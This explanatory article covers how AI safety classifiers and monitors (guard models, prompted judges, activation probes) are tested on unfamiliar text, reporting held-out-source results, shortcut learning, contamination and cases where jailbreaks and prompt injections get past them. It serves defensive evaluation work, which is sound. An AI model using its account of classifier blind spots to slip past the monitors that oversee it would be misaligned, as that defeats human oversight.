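# Do safety classifiers work on kinds of text missing from their training data? How to test before release

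## What safety classifiers do, and what makes a text unfamiliar to them

A safety classifier is a model that scores text entering or leaving an AI system as harmful or harmless. The text may be a user's prompt, the system's reply, or an agent trace. An agent trace is the record of an AI agent's run, including the requests, the agent's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a web browser, and the tools' output. Developers run these classifiers alongside the main model because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make it refuse reliably. A written policy defines what counts as harmful, which can range from harassment to help with biological weapons.

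Most safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, and no set of examples covers everything people write. A classifier trained on short English chat messages may later have to score Swahili questions, film scripts, chemistry notes and hundred-page log files. Researchers call text of a kind that is absent or rare in the training data "out-of-distribution"; a plainer name is "unfamiliar input". Whether a text is unfamiliar depends on the classifier's training data, so good results for one classifier on Swahili are weak evidence about another.

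Safety classifiers began as toxicity filters for social media and comment sections, small models that scored a comment as abusive or not. The current style of classifier dates from 2023, when Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and replies. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, credits the Llama Guard family with pioneering this approach and tests ten such public models, including Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Each Llama Guard model came with a fixed list of harms. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Meta first used six categories and later an industry list of 13 hazards, and trained and tested each version using its own list.

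### Guard models, prompted judges and activation probes

A guard model, such as Llama Guard, is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to mark prompts, replies or agent traces as safe or unsafe. It is a separate model, so it costs extra to run. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the added cost at about 25% when Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku filters text for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

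A prompted judge is a general language model with no special training. The developer gives it a written policy and the text, and asks for a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, joined each user's text to a fixed detection prompt and took the answer from one of Google's Gemini models. The developer can change the policy just by editing the prompt, but a judge as capable as the main model can double the cost of serving each request.

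An activation probe does not read the text at all. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe takes those numbers from one layer of the model and turns them into a score. In the simplest version the probe multiplies the activations *x* of each token by a learned set of weights *w*, averages over the *n* tokens, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

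score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b )

Training finds the *w* and *b* that best separate the labelled harmful examples from the harmless ones, and leaves the main model unchanged. The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the main model already computes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that its cost is more than 10,000 times lower than that of a language model doing the same job. But a probe fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer who updates the main model has to train and test a new probe. The probe's training data can also cover fewer kinds of text than the main model's. For example, the main model may understand Swahili well even though the probe's few thousand training examples contain none.

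Guard models are starting to resemble prompted judges. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a built-in policy of more than 80 risk types, which an operator can narrow, extend or replace when using the model.

Developers often chain these kinds of classifier in a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute passes its uncertain cases to one that needs more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues built, the probe's very low and very high scores are final, and the judge can receive less than 10% of the traffic. If the probe gives a harmful text of a new kind a confidently low score, the judge never receives it, even if the judge would have classified it correctly.

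### What a developer does with a flag

Frontier developers now run several of these classifiers at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast topical classifier that checks every conversation for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity content. It sends what it finds to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply OpenAI's list of threats, which can block the reply. For higher-risk uses, activation probes run while the model is writing. If a probe flags the output, the output pauses for a separate check, then resumes or stops. Another monitor checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the run. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban accounts that collect enough flags. Google has also put probes into its public Gemini products.

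Anthropic reroutes flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Early on, the company reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the flag triggers. A needless fallback gives the user a somewhat worse answer, while a needless stop can end hours of an agent's work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users to expect some stops of legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

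A classifier's results also depend on whether it checks the prompt or the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the share of harmful items that the company's monitors caught on a deliberately hard test set. In biology, they caught 87.7% from the prompt, 89.7% from the reply and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. Checking both the prompt and the reply seems to have helped a good deal in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity, where the two checks probably missed many of the same items.

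### Scores, thresholds and the numbers built on them

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system flags an item. Every other number follows from counting. Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of that same number, the false positives and the missed harmful items, which here is 160 / (160 + 45 + 20), or 0.71.

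Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately flags some requests that are probably benign. This "safety margin" reduces misses but annoys more users.

AUC, which doesn't require a threshold, is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every harmful item scores above every harmless one. But AUC averages over false positive rates no developer would accept, so Cunningham and colleagues judged it unreliable. They used a version that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low rates more weight.

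### A change of text, of rule or of traffic

A classifier's results can become outdated in three ways, and people often call all three "shift". The table applies each to the invented test above, with the same classifier and threshold.

| What happens | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| The text changes: a new genre, with 50 of 100 harmful and 90 of 900 harmless items flagged | 50% | 10% | 36% | 0.42 |
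| The traffic changes: harmful items fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| The rule changes: 90 items once harmless now count as harmful, 30 of them flagged | 58% | 1.9% | 88% | 0.70 |

When the kind of text changes, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. An ideal classifier would be unaffected, but *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that any other classifier can get worse, and the old results don't show by how much. Every number in the row can change. AUC may not reflect the damage. If every Swahili prompt scored 0.3 lower than its English translation, harmful Swahili prompts would still outscore harmless ones as often as before, so AUC on the Swahili prompts alone would stay the same while recall at the old threshold fell sharply.

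A change in the share of harmful traffic, known as label shift or prior probability shift, is milder because harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) explains that the classifier therefore still flags the same fraction of each class. Recall, the false positive rate and AUC stay the same as a result, but precision and F1 can change a great deal. In the table they fall almost to zero, although the classifier is exactly as good as it was. An F1 measured on a test set that is half harmful therefore predicts little about live traffic.

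If the scores are calibrated probabilities, Bayes' theorem can correct them for the new mix of harmful and harmless text. The corrected odds that an item is harmful equal its original odds multiplied by the new odds of harm in the traffic and divided by the old odds of harm. For example, if the share of harmful prompts falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, a score of 50% becomes about 0.9%.

When the rule changes, the correct labels can change even if the text and the classifier's output stay the same. This is concept shift, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls the hardest kind of shift, since nothing in the training data can prepare a model for an arbitrary new definition. In the table, recall drops by 22 points and F1 barely changes, although the classifier flags the same texts as before. Only relabeling the test set under the new rule can correct the measurements.

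In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, with detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. Fallbacks in biology fell by about 85%. The drop reflects both a narrower rule and a classifier that draws finer distinctions, so it doesn't measure how much errors fell under a fixed rule. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code and widened the safety margin in the same release, so a difference in flag rates between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would be hard to interpret.

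Prompted judges and policy-reading guard models should in principle cope with a new rule, because it is part of their input, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *LPG* (2026) tests this by deleting from the policy only the rule that an item breaks, then counting how often the verdict correctly changes to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in 36%, which suggests that it was mostly applying an idea of harm fixed in training. Existing moderation models in *FlexGuard* (2026) got substantially worse when only the strictness changed, even with a threshold tuned for each level. Nearly all the models in *SafePyramid* (2026) did worse as policies moved from independent rules to rules with exceptions, and worst on unfamiliar policy frameworks, so the policy itself can be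 an unfamiliar text.

### Unfamiliar text and evasive text

A nurse who asks about drug doses in Tagalog and someone who rewords a request until the classifier passes it may both produce text unlike the training data, but the two cases call for different tests. For text that is not meant to evade the classifier, a developer can collect a representative sample and estimate average recall. A recall of 95% means that the classifier misses about one harmful item in twenty. Someone trying to evade the classifier can search for an item it misses and then reuse it, so average recall gives little assurance against evasion.

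A classifier can do well on ordinary text and poorly against deliberate attacks, or the reverse. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that handled long inputs much better than earlier ones, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. OpenAI acknowledges that the UK government's AI Security Institute found cybersecurity jailbreaks (ways past the safeguards) that worked across many requests in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. The reverse happened with Fable 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often than its predecessor.

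Test sets often contain prompts that are both new and written as attacks. The 145 new prompts in Young's study were absent from public benchmarks, and most were written as attacks, so a low score on them does not show which property lowered it.

### Shortcut learning

A classifier can miss a harmful request that any reader would recognise, just because the request is in a new format. A common reason is shortcut learning. Training rewards any feature that separates the labels, even one unrelated to harm.

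Suppose a developer takes all the harmless training texts from an archive of office emails and all the harmful ones from chat logs. Only the emails have greetings, sign-offs and full sentences, so a model can classify every training text correctly from cues such as "Dear" and "Kind regards", without using the content. A model that learns this shortcut gives low scores to harmful requests formatted as emails, which reduces recall, and high scores to harmless chat messages, which raises the false positive rate. Guard models and activation probes can both learn such shortcuts because both are trained on labelled examples. A prompted judge isn't trained on labelled examples for this task, though it may have biases from its general training.

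Developers usually test a classifier on a random share of the data, such as a tenth, that they set aside before training. This doesn't catch the fault, because the set-aside data has the same harmless emails and harmful chats, so the shortcut works there as well as it did in training. Researchers have measured such shortcuts in real safety classifiers by testing them on sources that were not in their training data.

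## Validating with whole data sources held out

A developer who trains a classifier, or who has its training data, can expose such shortcuts with a held-out-source test. The developer sets aside one whole source, such as the email archive, trains the classifier on everything else, and tests it on the emails.

Medical researchers use the same method, holding out whole clinical studies. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* describes a check of the method against studies kept completely separate. Performance on those studies was substantially lower than the estimates from random splits, and the gap was much smaller for estimates made by leaving out one study at a time.

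### Listing the sources

The developer first lists every training source with its genre, language, subject, format and share of harmful items. Before any training, this list can show where the classifier might learn a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. The only dataset listed as multilingual contains only jailbreaks, and the only one with tool calls contains only attacks. A classifier trained on this mix could learn to treat foreign languages and tool calls as harmful in themselves.

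Fomin's classifier may have learned something like this about language. Fomin broke down its score for one English jailbreak prompt by feature, and the third-largest contribution towards "harmful" came from a feature associated with non-English or encoded text. This is a single prompt, and the feature's label only summarizes the texts that activate it most strongly.

Sources that share material should be held out together. Fomin treated two password-guessing datasets as one because both use the same system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Shared material can be harder to spot, as in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), where the datasets for general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection contain the same underlying requests in different forms. (A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads, such as an email or web page, to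 redirect the model.) A developer who held out only the jailbreaks would be testing on requests that were already in the training data in plain form.

Duplicate prompts and shared templates cause the same problem. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split in which 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy was 75.5% when three types of attack were left out of training.

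### Leaving each source out in turn

With the list finished, the developer runs a loop:

1. Set one source aside, with anything that shares its material.
2. Train a new classifier on all the other sources, using the same settings each time.
3. Score the missing source at a threshold fixed in advance, and record recall and the false positive rate.
4. Put the source back and repeat until every source has had its turn.

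In symbols, with sources D₁ to D_K,

held-out score for Dᵢ = Metric( f₋ᵢ , Dᵢ )

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every source except Dᵢ. The choice of metric depends on the source. One that contains only harmful items gives a recall and no false positive rate, and one that contains only harmless items gives the reverse. AUC needs both kinds.

Harmless sources should also be held out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports 99.98% recall on attack families missing from training, with no false positives. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would have scored just as well.

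Developers should choose the threshold and other settings using only the training sources. Fomin kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, but for most of the base models used held-out accuracy to choose which layer of activations to read. This probably inflates the results a little. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer and token that the probe read. A developer with plenty of sources can reserve a few that aren't used to choose any settings. Kramár and colleagues did something similar for Google's Gemini probes, choosing test sets that all differ in kind from both the training data and the data used to compare designs.

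This method requires K rounds of training. For a probe, the main model has to process each text only once, and each round then takes minutes. For a guard model, every round is a full fine-tuning run, which can take too much compute to be practical. Grouping 20 sources into four or five families would reduce the number of rounds, though each classifier would then train on less data. The loop tests the training method and the collection of data rather than the released classifier, which will normally have trained on all the sources.

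Results are best reported separately for each source. Many researchers also report a pooled AUC, computed from all K classifiers' scores in one list, but a score of 0.6 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran the loop on 29 datasets and found that one probe design had an average AUC of 0.844 within datasets and 0.747 on the pooled list. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) prove a related bias for tests that leave out single items. Removing a harmful item slightly lowers the share of harmful items in the training data, which shifts the model's score for that item toward harmless. Removing 10,000 harmful prompts at once should have a larger effect, unless the training gives harmful and harmless items equal total weight, as it did in *Latent Undertow*.

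### How far the results fall

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier is a simple probe like those described earlier, except that it uses only the last token of the user's message instead of averaging over all tokens.

Fomin first ran ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The probe reached an AUC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.997 on the official test sets from six of the datasets. The held-out-source test gave 0.912, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from 0.4% under cross-validation to 8.8%. Fomin reports a gap between cross-validation and the held-out-source test of 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

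The table gives the share of prompts that the Llama-3.1-8B probe classified correctly. The last column covers the six datasets with official test sets and uses different prompts from the column before it.

| Source | Contents | Harmful | Correct, source left out | Correct, source in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Tool records with planted instructions | 100% | 98.9% | |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% | |
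| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| LLMail | Emails with planted instructions | 100% | 71.4% | |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | 55.8% | |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests, some with context | 100% | 42.8% | |
| BIPIA | Emails, code and tables, mostly with planted instructions | 95% | 63.1% | |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly role-play jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% | |
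| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Enron | Office emails | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied user prompts | 0% | 92.4% | |
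| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering requests | 0% | 95.1% | |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | 98.0% | |
| Dolly 15k | Instructions | 0% | 99.6% | |

In the Enron row, the probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails it hadn't trained on when others were in its training data, but 17.4%, or about one in six, when none were. A plausible reason is that nearly all the emails left in training came from LLMail and BIPIA and carried attacks, so the probe learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of harm.

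The gap is larger than average on the harder sources, because the average includes collections such as Dolly and OpenOrca that are easy under either test. On the five datasets with a fair number of both harmful and harmless prompts, the average gap was 12.5 points. The type of harm did not predict the result well. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, yet recall was 90.8% on one and 42.8% on the other, and leaving out both together cut accuracy on them by a further 26.5 points. Thresholds also carried over badly, with the best threshold for F1 ranging from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

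Results varied most on InjecAgent. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 98.9% of its attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, recall was 28.7% from one layer and 64.8% from another. Even with the base model fixed at Llama-3.1-8B, David and colleagues found that recall ranged from 6.6% to 100% across five probe designs. A held-out result therefore applies only to one combination of base model, layer and probe, and a developer who changes any of them has to run the loop again.

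The 98.9% on InjecAgent also overstates the probe's performance, because Fomin's collection has no harmless tool records and a probe that flagged every tool record would score 100%. David and colleagues later tested five probe designs on data that included two harmless collections of tool use. When they left APIGen-MT out of training, all five designs wrongly flagged at least 97% of its records. When they left out xLAM, three designs flagged between 78% and nearly 100% of its records, while the other two flagged under 1%. Overall, the five designs fell from an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation to averages between 0.81 and 0.92. Fomin co-authored that work and many of the datasets are the same, so it extends the original result more than it independently replicates it.

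### Why a familiar source helps so much

If a classifier can identify which dataset a prompt came from, it can often infer the label, because 11 of the 17 sources in the table are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations that the main probe uses, and 96.6% of the time using a different representation of the same model's activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

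That other representation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that rewrites activations as a very long list of features, of which only a few dozen are active at once. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as role-play or chemistry. Fomin trained a probe on these features and asked how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. The measure is called retention:

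rⱼ = the smallest value, over all sources i, of ( wⱼ without Dᵢ ) / ( wⱼ with all sources )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on every source. Its weight is 1.9 without the emails, 2.1 without the chat logs, and 0.06 without a third source. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.03. Nearly all of the feature's weight as a sign of harm came from the third source. One feature in Fomin's test kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. A negative retention means that leaving out a source turns the feature from a sign of harm into a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

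Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14% to 56%. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on harmful ones and mainly identified a dataset. The other six were clearly more common in harmful prompts, so a developer who checked only how often each feature appears in harmful and harmless text would have mistaken them for genuine signs of harm.

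Removing all 14 of these shortcuts from the probe changed the average held-out AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

In a second experiment that gives more direct evidence about the cause, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Held-out performance fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Results on single datasets varied widely, with LLMail gaining 21.4 points and InjecAgent losing 34.4. If information about the source were separate from information about harm, held-out performance should have risen or stayed the same. The two seem to overlap, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

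### Seven fixes that left the gap open

Deleting those directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. Six used Llama-3.1-8B and the last used Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises the classifier for keeping information about the source | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
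| Weighting prompts so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Weighting prompts so that every category of attack counts equally | −0.8 |
| Rebalancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the 8-point gap. Adversarial training improved performance on BIPIA by 13 points but reduced it on Mosscap by 9, and its results varied from run to run. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one may exist.

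All seven rework prompts the developer already has, and adding new examples may help more. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe flagged 80% of conversations that matched an attack but contained no injection. A probe trained with matched harmless examples flagged 17%, although this was in applications that its training data covered.

### Probes that learn the form of a request

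Fomin's analysis shows that probes depend on their data sources, but it does not identify the cues they pick up. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for those cues by editing prompts. For seven base models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on a random test split. On unseen datasets, the probes correctly passed 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but flagged only 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. Using larger base models did not consistently improve the results.

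Training on a single pair of datasets is a harsh setup. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, Wang and colleagues got a recall of 15% or 42% on AdvBench, depending on the harmful dataset used in training. Fomin's probe used the same base model but was trained on many more sources, and its recall was 90.8%. Wider training seems to help a great deal with some unfamiliar sources, but Fomin's probe still missed more than half of HarmBench.

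Wang and colleagues then ran three controlled experiments. In the first, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. In the second, GPT-4o reworded the innocent prompts without changing their meaning, and the share the probes correctly passed rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request. The third experiment used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

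When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, however, three of the base models flagged at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and passed at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The models had the knowledge needed to judge the requests, but the probes had not learned to use it from their training data.

Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on random splits. This shows that the datasets are easy to separate by wording, though the probes may rely on something else. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), activation probes beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 points in most comparisons, but in one of the paper's tests, prompt length alone reached an AUC of 0.995. Both baselines take minutes to run. If length or word counts nearly separate the labels, developers should put little trust in results from a random split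 of that data.

The training data is probably more at fault than the probes themselves. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and tested them on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic. AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86, and classifiers that used only the words also lost accuracy. When Schwarz trained on matched pairs instead, the probes could again separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on all three models.

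### Guard models and prompted judges

Guard models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar sources. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) train LR-GUARD, their guard model built on Llama-3.1-8B, on one of three datasets at a time and test it on all three. This takes less compute than the full loop, which matters when each training run needs a lot of it. Each cell below gives F1 averaged over three runs, with recall and the false positive rate from one of those runs in brackets.

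| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 (90%, 16%) | 82.9 (88%, 18%) | 70.4 (86%, 4%) |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 (94%, 40%) | 88.9 (87%, 6%) | 69.3 (91%, 5%) |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 (72%, 12%) | 73.8 (63%, 7%) | 83.7 (85%, 1%) |

F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, so scores can be compared fairly only within a column. Training on a different dataset lowered F1 by 6 to 15 points, far more than the variation between runs, which was about one point at most. Models with similar F1 scores can make opposite kinds of errors. On AEGIS2.0, the model trained on WildGuardMix caught 94% of the harmful prompts but flagged 40% of the harmless ones, while the model trained on ToxicChat caught 72% and flagged 12%.

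Some of these errors may arise because the three datasets come from different teams with their own definitions of harm. A prompt labelled harmless in AEGIS2.0 could be labelled harmful in WildGuardMix. The same problem affects any held-out-source test on public data. A developer can measure it by relabelling a few hundred items from each source under the policy the classifier is meant to enforce.

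A developer using a ready-made guard model usually can't retrain it without one of its training sources, but can still compare its results across data sources. Fomin ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 on the same collection. It flagged 97.4% of direct harmful requests, 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of injections hidden in documents and emails, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. It could not process InjecAgent because it cannot read tool definitions. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, not planted instructions, which is consistent with its much higher detection rate on direct harmful requests. Fomin's probe, with its threshold set to give the same 3.0% false positive rate, caught 63.9%, 55.6% and 60.4% of the three types respectively.

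Prompted judges have no labelled training sources to hold out, but their instructions can matter as much as training data. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four different instructions on about 10,000 prompts from three injection datasets and three harmless ones.

| Instruction to the judge | Recall on injections | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
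| Mentions injections in outside material | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Recall varied more than eightfold with no change to the model. Checking false positives by source shows that the "security analyst", which otherwise looks impressive, flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. The judge is a small model, and current frontier models may be less sensitive to wording. A developer who compares several instructions and keeps the best has still fitted the judge to the test data, and should measure that instruction on sources not used to choose it.

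### How much depends on the choice of sources

Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC on Llama-3.1-8B. The interval is narrow because there are 105,000 prompts, but it accounts only for chance in which prompts were selected within these datasets. For predicting how the classifier will do on an unfamiliar source, the relevant sample is the 17 sources. Recall on the six all-harmful sources averages 73% and ranges from 43% to 99%, so recall on another such source could fall almost anywhere in that range.

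The sources also have to resemble the text that the classifier will receive after release. Otherwise, Fomin warns, the held-out results may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. He also warns that the test will understate the gap if the datasets were built in similar ways. Wang and colleagues' findings show how that could happen. If every harmful source consists of short, blunt commands, the classifier can learn the same shortcut from the remaining sources when one is left out, and the held-out score stays high. Fomin suggests choosing sources with different formats and types of attack, then checking them with the classifier that predicts which dataset a text came from. Two sources that it cannot tell apart are probably too similar to count as separate tests.

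Fomin also stresses that the test uses fixed text and does not measure how well the classifier resists people who adapt their inputs to get past it.

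## Testing a finished classifier with fresh prompts and red teams

A company that buys or downloads a safety classifier usually cannot see the training data, so it cannot retrain the classifier with one source left out. It can only give the classifier text and check the verdicts. Public benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to get, but the developer may have trained on the test items. Prompts written after the developer finished the classifier provide better evidence, as does a red team, a group of people who search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

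### Benchmark contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. Publicly available safety datasets reuse one another's prompts, so a developer who avoids a benchmark can still train on its prompts through another dataset. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that paraphrases and translations of test items also cause contamination, and that a filter that looks for shared strings of words misses them.

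Training on test questions can raise scores a lot, but the effect varies. In one experiment, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and separately on a mix of about 14,000 that included three copies of six whole benchmarks. The average score on those benchmarks was 42.5% with the clean data and 53.3% with the mix. The score on one mathematics benchmark rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another did not change. The benchmarks tested reasoning, not safety labeling, but the results suggest that a buyer can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

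A collapse on unseen data doesn't prove contamination, because the new data may test a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a small detector from the company Protect AI, had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The detector caught none of the harmful prompts, but it was designed to spot jailbreaks and injections. The JailbreakBench prompts were plain requests, half of them harmful, so a detector that did its own job perfectly could still score zero on them.

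### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 newly written. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects overfitting to public benchmarks, perhaps because benchmark prompts were in the training data, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise.

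The accuracy figures are hard to compare because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard model that rarely flags anything gets most of those 500 right and so looks much better on the public set. Young's totals are detailed enough to calculate recall, but only as ranges, because Young does not report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model passed. The table covers eight of the models.

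| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap in points | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
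| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap almost disappears when measured by recall, which is at most 3 points lower on the new prompts. The model misses about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard-8B does perform worse on the new prompts, with recall at least 53 points lower.

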